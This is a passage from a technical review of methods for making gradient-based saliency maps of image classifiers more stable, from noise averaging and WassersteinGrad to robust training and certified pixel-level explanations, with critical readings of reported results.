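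| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

A soft pullback greatly improves stability and takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass. Replacing gradients with pullbacks inside SmoothGrad and two other procedures helped in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks and five measures. It hurt in seven and made no clear difference in seven.

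The infidelity figures may exaggerate the improvement. Infidelity is a squared error, so unless the experimenter rescales the maps, a noisy map can score better just by becoming fainter. Scoring a blank map would show how much of the gain could come from this fading. Results were weaker for the transformer PVT, which improved in 13 of 20 comparisons, than for the two convolutional networks, which improved in 33 of 40. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not soften attention because they consider the independence assumption less plausible there.

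### Highlights that move

Averaging pixel by pixel works best if noise changes the brightness of each highlight but not its position. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* that noise also moves the highlights. A pixel-by-pixel average would then smear a sharp highlight over all the places where it appeared.

Max pooling can cause such movement. In a block where the two largest values are 0.9 and 0.8, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each makes the smaller one exceed the larger about 24 percent of the time. The whole gradient then goes to a different position. This moves it only one cell in the pooled layer, but deep in a network a cell can span 16 pixels or more of the image.

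Noise can also alter a saliency map through attention. The attention weights set how much each patch takes from the others, and they also multiply the gradient during backpropagation, so a change in attention redirects the saliency. Essafouri and colleagues cite a proof that attention's rate of change has no upper limit across all possible inputs. It does have one when inputs are limited to a fixed range, as pixel values are. They also use a model in which patches behave like attracting particles that can settle into different clusters, and noise might push them from one cluster to another. They describe this analysis as diagnostic rather than formal, and it does not establish how large the effect is.

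WassersteinGrad replaces the ordinary average with one that takes position into account:

1. Compute the gradient map for each of 20 noisy copies, with σ at 20 percent of the input's range.
2. Take absolute values and divide each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1.
3. Find the map μ that minimises Σᵢ W²(μ, μᵢ), where the μᵢ are the maps from step 2.

Each way of rearranging the saliency in one map to match the other has a total, found by multiplying each amount of saliency moved by the square of the distance it moves and adding the results. W² is the smallest such total. The minimising map is a Wasserstein barycentre. Computing it exactly would take too long on a large grid, so the software adds a penalty that makes the problem easier but blurs the result. A second version multiplies the barycentre by the plain gradient to recover the signs lost in step 2.

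Suppose half of the noisy copies produce maps with all their saliency at pixel 4, and the other half produce maps with all of it at pixel 6. An ordinary average shows two highlights at half strength. The barycentre shows a single highlight at pixel 5, where none of the maps had any saliency. This is sensible for a single feature whose position is uncertain, such as a weather front. But if noise makes a classifier switch between an animal's two eyes, the barycentre would highlight the area between them.

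Essafouri and colleagues tested the method on a network that forecasts weather over France on a grid with cells of about 2.5 kilometres. They mapped how the forecast rainfall around Paris depends on high-altitude wind in 100 episodes of heavy rain. Moderate noise changed the forecast error by less than 1 percent but moved the map's centre of mass by 10 to 15 kilometres, or four to six cells. The brightest point moved by up to about 32 kilometres in one-hour forecasts and 115 kilometres in five-hour forecasts, for which the network runs five times on its own output.

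These distances are weaker evidence of moving highlights than they seem. If a highlight lies 100 cells from the centre of the map and noise adds an even background that makes up 5 percent of the total saliency, the centre of mass moves by five cells although the highlight does not move. The brightest point can also jump from one highlight to another when only their strengths change. Essafouri and colleagues give more direct evidence in one example, where they computed the smallest rearrangement that turns a map into its noisy version. Saliency disappeared from some places and reappeared right beside them.

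In one-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad maps changed about 21 times less than SmoothGrad maps on a worst-case measure of stability that ignores overall brightness. To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the top 1 to 15 percent of each map and counted how often this changed the forecast more than masking random cells did. In five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017, so the test showed no clear difference between them. WassersteinGrad took 14.6 seconds per map and SmoothGrad took 7.4.

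Blurring probably explains part of the extra stability. On 25 episodes, a hundredfold increase in the penalty that blurs the barycentre lowered the instability measure from 0.35 to 0.06 and barely changed faithfulness (0.851 to 0.848). Comparing WassersteinGrad with a SmoothGrad map blurred to the same degree would show how much the transport step contributes.

None of these experiments used photographs. The forecasting network shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, so the experiments do not test the max-pooling explanation. The idea may still apply to image classifiers, since tests on small images of digits and clothing found that many of the brightest pixels move only a short distance. But photographs often contain several separate features, and a barycentre can then point to the wrong place. Essafouri and colleagues leave other networks and kinds of data to future work.

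### DAVE and the gradients of transformers

DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues' method for vision transformers, discards part of the gradient before averaging. They split each layer's derivative into the layer's input-dependent weights, which they call the effective transformation, and a variation term, which describes how those weights change with the input. DAVE keeps only the effective transformation, which it computes by treating attention weights, normalisation factors and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass.

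Dropping the variation term can reverse the sign of a derivative. The activation function GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = −1, the effective transformation is Φ(−1) = 0.16 and the variation term is −0.24. The full derivative is their sum, −0.08, so a small increase in z lowers the output although DAVE assigns a positive weight. In a ReLU network, the weights are constant except where a unit switches on or off, so between switches the variation term is zero and dropping it doesn't change the gradient.

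The effective transformation still contains grid patterns from the patches, which DAVE removes by averaging:

1. Add noise to the image, then shift it by up to 10 percent of its width and height, rotate it by up to 20 degrees and flip it horizontally half the time.
2. Compute the effective transformation for the altered image.
3. Undo the shift, rotation and flip on the resulting map.
4. Repeat this 50 times, average the maps and multiply the average by the original image.

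The patch grid stays fixed to the frame when the photograph moves. After step 3, the object is back in its original position in every map, but the grid is in a different place in each one, so averaging keeps the object and blurs the grid. For an image 224 pixels wide, the shifts reach 22 pixels, more than the 16-pixel width of a patch.

Wróbel and colleagues chose the range of rotations by testing the classifier on 6,000 images. Class probabilities changed less for rotations within 20 degrees than for larger ones. In the noisiest copies for standard transformers, the image has half its original contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 in the network's input units. Using more than 50 copies did not improve the test scores further.

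The test of how well the maps locate objects used 500 two-by-two grids of photographs from four different classes. It measured the share of positive saliency for a class that fell on the correct photograph. A uniform map would score 25 percent. The comparison includes LeGrad, a method based on attention gradients, and two versions of LRP for transformers.

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
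|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| Best of LRP and LeGrad | 58.4% | 55.5% | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

SmoothGrad barely improved on input times gradient, so averaging over noise alone does little for these transformers. DAVE led its closest rival by 1.3 to 11.9 points. In a second test, which measured the share of positive saliency inside a box around the object, DAVE led by 0.5 to 2.6 points on three networks and trailed by 2.2 on ViT-B. It also did best on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B in a test that removed the least salient pixels first and measured how long the class probability stayed high.

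These tests mostly measure location. For stability, Wróbel and colleagues show example maps of an image before and after a 5-degree rotation and a shift of 20 pixels sideways and 8 pixels vertically. DAVE's highlights stay on the same features, while those of two rival methods do not. Average similarity over many images would be stronger evidence.

The ablation adds the steps one at a time and also consists of example maps. Dropping the variation term removes much of the irregular noise, averaging over moved images removes the grid, and adding noise smooths what remains. The contribution of splitting the gradient cannot be determined without scores for each step. Averaging the ordinary gradient over the same moved and noisy copies would show this.

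### What each method leaves out

SmoothDiff has the same aim as SmoothGrad, so the table lists only SmoothGrad.

| Method | What the map leaves out | Passes per map |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Ripples in the score that are narrow compared with the noise | About 50 |
| Low-pass filter | Fine spatial detail | 1 |
| Soft pullback | Abrupt switching in ReLUs and max pooling | About 1 |
| WassersteinGrad | Signs, and differences in position between noisy copies | 20, plus the transport step |
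| DAVE | Changes in the layers' weights, and patterns fixed to the frame | 50 |

The differences between these methods matter most when the classifier relies on fine detail. For example, the linear classifier with checkerboard weights has an accurate checkerboard gradient map for every image. SmoothGrad and soft pullbacks leave this map unchanged, because a linear model has no ripples or switches. A low-pass filter erases it. DAVE nearly erases it too, because shifting the image by one pixel and then shifting the resulting map back reverses every sign. The barycentre is uniform grey because all the magnitudes are equal. The last three maps would mislead someone checking whether a classifier relies on fine texture.

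Averaging over noisy copies of an image can stabilize a saliency map only against the kinds of change that those copies contain. For example, the toy model that uses only the mean brightness of each half of an image has an unstable map when the whole image gets brighter. SmoothGrad adds independent noise to each pixel, which barely changes those means, so its map for this model is about as sensitive to brightening as the plain gradient map.

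## Changing the network or its training

Another approach is to retrain or redesign the classifier so that its plain gradient map is clean and stable. The map is still computed the same way, but it describes a different model.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ), the error on an image x with label y. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

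min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. For each batch, the program searches for a damaging δ, usually in several small steps, and then updates the weights on the altered images. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so training with a ten-step search takes about eleven times as much computation.

Researchers developed adversarial training to stop attacks on the predicted label, and cleaner saliency maps were a side effect. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) observed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features people can see. Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that these networks rely more on shape, which could give their maps more structure. Bansal and colleagues later found that the networks' pixel rankings were much steadier under noise. Researchers have offered several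 explanations for these effects, which are compatible but lead to different predictions.

Gong, Dou and Farnia conclude in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that adversarial training acts roughly like ordinary training with a penalty on ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss. For a small pixel change δ, the loss at x + δ is about L(x) + δ·∇L(x). If each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst δ moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which adds ε‖∇L‖₁. This penalty favours maps with a few bright pixels. For example, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute derivatives sum to 1 and 2.

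This explains sparse maps but not steady ones. In the two-pixel ReLU model, the map jumps between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are both as sparse as possible and have the same penalty.

**Lower curvature.** Adversarial training also penalises a loss that bends sharply upwards near an image. For a one-layer model S = g(w·x), *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives the bound

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ max|g″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

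so training that reduces the curvature of g or the size of the weights limits how far the map can move. This explanation does predict steadier maps, but the bound covers a single layer, and consistent predictions do not guarantee a smooth gradient.

**Distance from the decision boundary.** Suppose a two-class model switches class where w·x = 0. The distance from an image x to that boundary is w·x/‖w‖, or ‖x‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. Moving the boundary away from a given image therefore means turning the gradient towards the image, so on this account the saliency map becomes more like the image. Etmann and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for networks that are linear near the image.

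Adversarial training discourages the network from relying on fine patterns that predict the label but that small pixel changes can reverse. If this is the main reason its saliency maps are cleaner, the maps reflect a real change in the features the network uses.

### Training the gradient to resemble the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, train for steady maps directly. Their method, ART, starts from the inequality

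max ‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖ ≤ 2 max ‖M(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖ + ε,

where ε is now the largest allowed length of δ. If the map stays close to the image throughout the neighbourhood, it cannot move far. Let c₁ be the cosine similarity between the image and the gradient for the correct class, and c₂ the similarity for the highest-scoring wrong class. The extra loss is

L_attr = log(1 + exp(−(c₁ − c₂))).

L_attr is 0.69 when the two similarities are equal and 0.47 when they are 0.6 and 0.1. Each batch starts with a three-step search for pixel changes that raise L_attr. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus 0.5 · L_attr on the altered images. Softplus replaces ReLU in the gradient calculation because softplus has a useful second derivative.

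The same argument works if any fixed picture, such as a bright oval, replaces the photograph, and the bound is even tighter because the ε term disappears. The inequality therefore gives no reason to prefer the photograph as the target. Choosing the photograph makes the map look plausible, but it can also put high saliency in the wrong place. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a gradient perfectly aligned with a photograph of a black cat on snow would highlight the snow.

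The table gives top-k overlap for integrated gradients after a search for the worst-case change of up to 8/255 per pixel. Accuracy on unaltered images is in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% (95.3%) | 69% (87.3%) | 93% (89.8%) |
| House numbers | 60% (95.7%) | 40% (92.8%) | 61% (95.5%) |
| Traffic signs | 69% (99.4%) | 86% (98.4%) | 92% (98.5%) |
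| Flowers | 38% (93.9%) | 81% (92.6%) | 80% (93.2%) |

Adversarial training made the maps of house numbers less stable, so it is not a dependable remedy by itself. ART did better on these images, but barely improved on ordinary training by this measure. In a harder test on CIFAR-10, which involved trying to turn each map into that of another image, top-k overlap with the original map was 71 percent for ART and 32 percent for adversarial training.

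ART's effect on accuracy depends on how the image changes. On CIFAR-10, ART raised accuracy from 49 to 85 percent on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 92 to 71 percent on images with simulated fog and from 88 to 57 percent on images with altered contrast.

### Penalising curvature

Wang and colleagues add a curvature penalty to the ordinary loss. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, minimises

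E[ L(x, y) + β·s·λ_max(H) ],

where λ_max(H) is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the pixels. The factor s, set to one million, brings the penalty to the scale of the loss, and β, set to 0.3, controls its strength. For a ReLU network they use the formula

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ,

where the columns of W are the gradients of the raw scores and p lists the class probabilities.

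Working out the case of two classes shows what the penalty rewards. If the raw scores have gradients w₁ and w₂ and the first class has probability p, the largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = p(1 − p)‖w₁ − w₂‖².

The network can lower this penalty by making the two gradients more alike or by becoming more confident. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty by about 89 percent even if W stays the same. The formula has no term for the jumps where a ReLU switches, so any reduction in those jumps is a side effect. Wang and colleagues mention another method, MMR, that pushes the switching boundaries away from each training image.

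The curvature penalty was tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images with two kinds of worst-case search. It made the maps steadier on nearly every measure and was about as effective as adversarial training. The penalty uses no altered images during training, so the network had not been trained on the changes used in the test. A method that directly penalises changes in integrated gradients gave the steadiest maps, but it took longer to train, reduced accuracy more and depended heavily on the initial weights.

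### Choosing the shape of the map

Gong and colleagues use the link between pixel changes and gradient penalties to design maps with a chosen structure. Their training objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ of (L(x + δ, y; θ) − h(δ)) ],

where h(δ) is the cost of a pixel change. To first order, this adds the penalty h*(g) to the ordinary loss, where g is the gradient of the loss and h*(g) = max over δ of (g·δ − h(δ)), the Fenchel conjugate of h.

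| Rule for the pixel change | Penalty on the gradient g | Intended map |
|---|---|---|
| No pixel value changes by more than ε | ε times the sum of absolute values | Few bright pixels |
| The change in each patch has a length of at most ε | ε times the sum of the gradient's lengths in all patches | Few bright patches |
| Each pixel value may change by ε₁ for free, with a quadratic cost beyond that | ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂² | Few bright pixels, chosen more consistently |

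For four pixels split into two patches of two, the gradients (3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 4, 0) both have a sum of 7, so the first rule treats them alike. Under the second rule, the patch lengths add up to 5 for the first gradient and 7 for the second, so training favours keeping the saliency in one patch. Another version penalises saliency outside the areas that human experts looked at. Because this training rewards agreement with the experts, such agreement is weak evidence that the network and the experts reached their conclusions in the same way.

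Gong and colleagues argue that cleaning up a finished map makes it less faithful to the network, and that their approach avoids this. In their example, deleting weak pixels raised sparsity from 42 to 72 percent but cut the map's score on a faithfulness test to 17 percent of the plain gradient map's. Training with the third rule reached 70 percent sparsity with a relative score of 100 percent, but that score is 100 percent by definition because the new map is the plain gradient map of the new network.

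A sparser map can also miss more of the important pixels. On artificial images with known important areas, training with the first rule left pixel accuracy at 89.8 percent but lowered recall, the share of important pixels that the map highlights, from 9.9 to 6.4 percent.

### Smoothing the feature maps

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a change to the network. After the first block of layers, the network blurs each feature map A with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter G, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights C, and adds the result to the original:

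A_new = A + C(G(A)).

The researchers trained networks on clothing images (FashionMNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal saliency and approaches 1 when one pixel has it all. Their second measure, relative output stability (ROS), compares the change in the map with the change in the raw scores z:

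ROS = max ‖(M(x) − M(x′)) / M(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖.

The division by M(x) is pixel by pixel, and lower values are better. The table gives results for plain gradient maps.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clothing: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Clothing: ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
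| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Under Gaussian noise that left the predicted label unchanged, adversarial training raised the SSIM between maps, and smoothing raised it further. Adversarial training worsened ROS, and smoothing only partly reversed this. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off between sparsity and stability.

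The trade-off may come partly from the ROS formula. A sparse map has many values near zero, and dividing by them magnifies tiny changes. Adversarial training also makes the raw scores change less, which shrinks the denominator. For example, a network whose map changes by 0.10 while its scores change by 1 has a ratio of 0.10. A second network whose map changes half as much, by 0.05, has a higher ratio of 0.20 if its scores change by only 0.25.

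Some of the differences in ROS may also be due to chance. The stated formula for the width of the Gaussian filter gives a standard deviation of about 34 for an image 224 pixels wide. With that standard deviation, the nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter are equal to within 0.1 percent, so the filter is practically a plain average. Yet on ImageNette the Gaussian version scored 2.77 and the plain averaging version scored 2.52. If the formula describes the software correctly, ROS can differ more between two training runs of the same design than it did with and without adversarial training.

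The accompanying user study had 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each saw maps from all three kinds of network for 20 images, in random order and without knowing which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating or share of choices | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
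| The map is sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants clearly preferred the cleaner maps, but smoothing added little to their trust, which stayed close to the neutral rating of 3. They also trusted the ordinary network less than the other two, although it was about ten points more accurate on both datasets in the study. The ratings therefore measure how convincing the maps look, and a clean map could lead users to trust a model more than its accuracy justifies.

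### Training with a high learning rate

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, propose a remedy that needs no search: use the highest learning rate at which training remains stable. The learning rate η determines how far the weights move at each update. Where the loss curves sharply as the weights change, large steps overshoot, so training can settle only in flatter places. Earlier theory puts the curvature with respect to the weights at no more than 2/η near the end of training. Combining this with a known link between weights and pixels gives

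average curvature with respect to the pixels ≤ 2/(ηc),

where c measures the strength of the network's internal signals relative to their sensitivity to the pixels. If c does not fall, a tenfold increase in η lowers this limit tenfold.

Mehrpanah and colleagues state that the curvature falls on average, but their proof does not establish this, because the actual curvature can be far below the limit. With c = 1, the limit is 200 at a learning rate η of 0.01 and 20 at 0.1, but the actual curvature could be 10 and 15. The gap to the limit would then shrink from 190 to 5 as η grows, as the proof assumes, even though the curvature rises. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

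They searched for the pixel changes that most altered the direction of each ImageNette image's saliency map. The sensitivity score is approximately the distance between the maps before and after the change, with both scaled to length 1, so it runs from 0 to about 2.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
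| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Softplus replaces ReLU after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The high learning rate performed about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training about four times slower. The network in the last row has the steadiest maps, but its accuracy is 10 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes, so stability alone is not enough to judge a method.

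With random noise, the plain gradient's sensitivity similarly fell from 0.23 to 0.15 on ResNet-50 and from 0.05 to 0.01 on the transformer, but Grad-CAM's sensitivity on ResNet-50 rose from 0.01 to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, a high learning rate lowered worst-case sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, while adversarial training lowered it more, to 0.18.

The ordinary ResNet-50 may also be a weak baseline. Its accuracy was 77 percent, while the smaller ResNet-18 in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reached 96.3 percent on the same ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training when the loss reached a set level and kept the ordinary learning rate low so that the competing methods would also work. The benefit could be smaller for a well-tuned network.

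### Why attention maps behave differently

Some explanations of transformers use the attention weights as a map. Most transformers calculate these weights with softmax, which makes them add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that how much such a map can change depends on its entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. If all the weight is on one patch, all of it can shift to another, which changes the map by a Euclidean distance of about 1.41. If the layer's minimum entropy is close to that of a uniform map, the weights can hardly change.

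Raising the learning rate steadies gradient maps, but it can make attention maps less stable because it concentrates the attention. With the lowest learning rates, the average attention entropy in the layers of ViT-B/16 was about 5.3, almost exactly the maximum for 196 patches. Those attention maps were steady because they were nearly uniform, so they contained very little information about which patches matter.

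Removing the softmax step and passing the attention inputs through GELU instead allowed a high learning rate to steady the attention maps too. The result depended strongly on the activation function. The change also prevents developers from reusing the weights of existing transformers, so they would have to train the model from scratch.

### Using the same evidence after a flip

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that making two gradient maps agree is not enough, because the network may still use different parts of the two images. Their method instead trains the network to rely on corresponding regions:

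1. Divide the image into 16 regions and start from a black image.
2. Add regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that best supports the predicted class. Stop when the score for that class reaches 0.7.
3. Flip the image horizontally and find the matching regions.
4. Penalise the network if another region scores higher than the matching one at any step, or comes within a set margin of it. Also penalise it if the matching regions together don't reach 0.7.

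For example, if the matching region scores 0.60 and the margin is 0.10, a rival scoring 0.55 adds 0.05 to the penalty before averaging, and a rival scoring 0.30 adds nothing. The penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small enough area.

Jiao and colleagues measured stability as the area shared by the regions selected before and after a flip, divided by the total area those regions cover. On 100 ImageNet classes, this score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger ViT-L/16. Two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps did not improve it.

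Much of this gain could come from smaller regions. The score includes a penalty when the combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, and in one test training reduced the average selected area for ViT-B/16 from 55 to 31 percent. Two unrelated regions that each cover 55 percent of an image would score about 0.08, while two that each cover 31 percent would score about 0.18. The change in size alone would therefore raise the score by about 0.10, compared with the reported rise of 0.13.

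The method also slightly improved accuracy on some kinds of altered images not used in training. ResNet-50 gained 0.7 percentage points on images rotated by 15 to 45 degrees and 0.9 points on shrunken images. ConvNeXt-B gained 0.8 points on shrunken images but lost 0.2 points on rotated ones.

The stability score uses the same region search as the training, so these results don't establish that gradient maps become steadier. Results were mixed when the researchers tested how well a gradient-based map located objects.

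### Costs and unfamiliar changes

The table compares five kinds of training by their accuracy and the computation they require. For each, it also lists the altered images used in training and in the main tests of map stability.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary and new | Extra computing | Altered images in training | Altered images in the map test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, CIFAR-10 | 95.3%, 89.8% | Three-step search per update | Worst-case pixel changes | Worst-case pixel changes of the same size |
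| Curvature penalty, CIFAR-10 | No significant loss reported | Curvature estimate per update | None | Worst-case pixel changes |
| Adversarial with smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 90.9%, 80.8% | 40-step search per update | Worst-case pixel changes | Random noise |
| High learning rate, ResNet-50 | 77%, 83% | None | Crops, flips and blended images | Worst-case pixel changes and random noise |
| Matching evidence, ViT-B/16 | 93.6%, 93.3% | 5.4 hours per pass through the training data instead of 2.6 | Horizontal flips | Horizontal flips |

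The curvature penalty and the high learning rate provide the best evidence that maps can remain stable under changes the network was not trained on, since neither method trained on worst-case pixel changes. None of the five map tests measured small shifts or rotations. Stability under small pixel changes does not establish stability under shifts, because retraining alone does not remove the strided convolutions and max pooling that make a network sensitive to shifts.

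### The map of a different model

One objection to retraining is that the new network's map is weak evidence about the original network. On ImageNette, accuracy was 96.3 percent after ordinary training and 66.6 percent after adversarial training with smoothing, so the two networks must disagree on at least 29.7 percent of the test images. When they do agree on the label, they may still use different features, and gradient maps can differ greatly even between networks trained in the same way.

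The reply is that the steadier network should replace the original, so that its gradient map describes the model in use without smoothing or filtering. Gong and colleagues argue similarly, keeping the definition of the map and changing the network. Jiao and colleagues add that correcting only the map does not fix the model's inconsistent use of evidence.

The reply works for a developer who has not yet released a model and can accept the loss of accuracy. A hospital choosing a new classifier could compare the candidates' error rates and maps. The reply does not help a patient who wants to know why last year's classifier flagged a scan, or an auditor examining a model already in use. Both need an explanation of the original model, even if its gradient map is noisy.

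## Proven guarantees of stability

An auditor who has to explain a model already in use can't replace it with a more stable one, but can still look for a guarantee that its saliency map is stable. Searching for damaging pixel changes can't provide that guarantee, because a better search might find a change that earlier searches missed. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* that defences of predicted labels have failed once attackers adapted to them.

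A certificate is a proof that no image change below a given size, called the radius, can alter a stated feature of the saliency map, though other features may still change. The stated feature might be that a certain pixel ranks in the top half, or that the maps before and after the change share at least 600 of their top 1,000 pixels.

### A vote at every pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. Their procedure needs only finished maps, so it works with any classifier and any saliency method:

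1. Mark the top K percent of the map's pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, recompute the map and mark it again. Do this for 100 noisy copies.
3. Count the votes for "important" and "unimportant" at each pixel.
4. Test whether the majority's share among all possible noisy copies exceeds a threshold τ, normally 0.75.
5. Certify the pixel as important or unimportant if it passes, and abstain if it doesn't.

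The test is necessary because 100 copies are only a sample. A pixel with a true share of 0.70 would get 75 or more votes about one time in six, and a 224 by 224 map has 50,176 pixels where this could happen.

Anani and colleagues take the test from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which developed it for programs that label every pixel of a scene. For each pixel, the software computes a p-value, the probability of a vote at least this one-sided if the true share were only τ. The Holm correction then sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. N is the number of pixels, and α is the highest allowed probability of certifying even one pixel wrongly, set to 0.001.

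With this correction, a pixel needs far more than 75 of the 100 votes. The first p-value threshold is 0.001/50,176, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the true share were 0.75, the probability of at least 96 votes would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is below this threshold, and the probability of at least 95 would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is above it. A pixel therefore needs 96 votes, unless more than four fifths of the pixels have already passed.

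The same arithmetic explains why every method's certified share fell to zero when Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95. Even a unanimous vote among 100 noisy copies then has a p-value of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.006, which is too high to pass. A unanimous vote would need 346 copies to pass.

### The radius

Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that mark a pixel as important. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share p falls most if the copies that mark the pixel as important all lie on the side of the cloud opposite to the move. Only the position along δ matters in that case, and the noise in that direction is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation σ. If δ has length r, the share falls to

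p_new = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The majority survives as long as p_new is above one half, which means r < σΦ⁻¹(p). Since p is greater than τ for a certified pixel, the radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

For σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674 and R is 0.101.

This argument proves only that a certified pixel won't switch between important and unimportant within the radius. Fischer and colleagues state a slightly stronger theorem, in which the pixel also stays certified throughout the radius, but the argument doesn't support this. A change of length 0.01 can lower a share from 0.76 to 0.74, which is below the threshold, and the procedure should then abstain.

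### How small a change of 0.10 is

The radius limits the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 numbers in a colour image. A radius of 0.10 allows each number to change by 0.00026 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the change is spread evenly. That is about a fifteenth of one brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store. Alternatively, about 650 of the numbers could change by one full step each.

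| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | Length |
|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel, by 25 steps | 0.098 |
| **Certified radius** | **0.10** |
| Every value, by one step | 1.5 |
| Smooth black-to-white ramp, moved one pixel | 1.7 |
| Single white pixel on black, moved one place | 2.4 |
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 3.9 |
| Every value, by 8 steps | 12.2 |
| One-pixel checkerboard, moved one pixel | 388 |

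Smilkov and colleagues added noise that viewers couldn't see but that was 39 times the radius. Ghorbani and colleagues let their searches change every value by up to 8 steps, about 120 times the radius. The map may well stay stable under such changes, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

Increasing the noise's standard deviation, σ, enlarges the radius in proportion but makes the noisy copies less like the original image. With τ at 0.75, a radius of 12.2 would require a σ of 18, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

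### Which maps pass

Anani and colleagues tested twelve saliency methods on four convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence, so typical photographs might give worse results.

When the researchers computed the maps at the pixels, the certified share was close to zero for most methods based on a backward pass, including input times gradient and integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) was the exception, with a certified share second only to that of RISE, which covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records the classifier's output. Certified shares were generally higher for maps computed at the network's last spatial layer and then enlarged.

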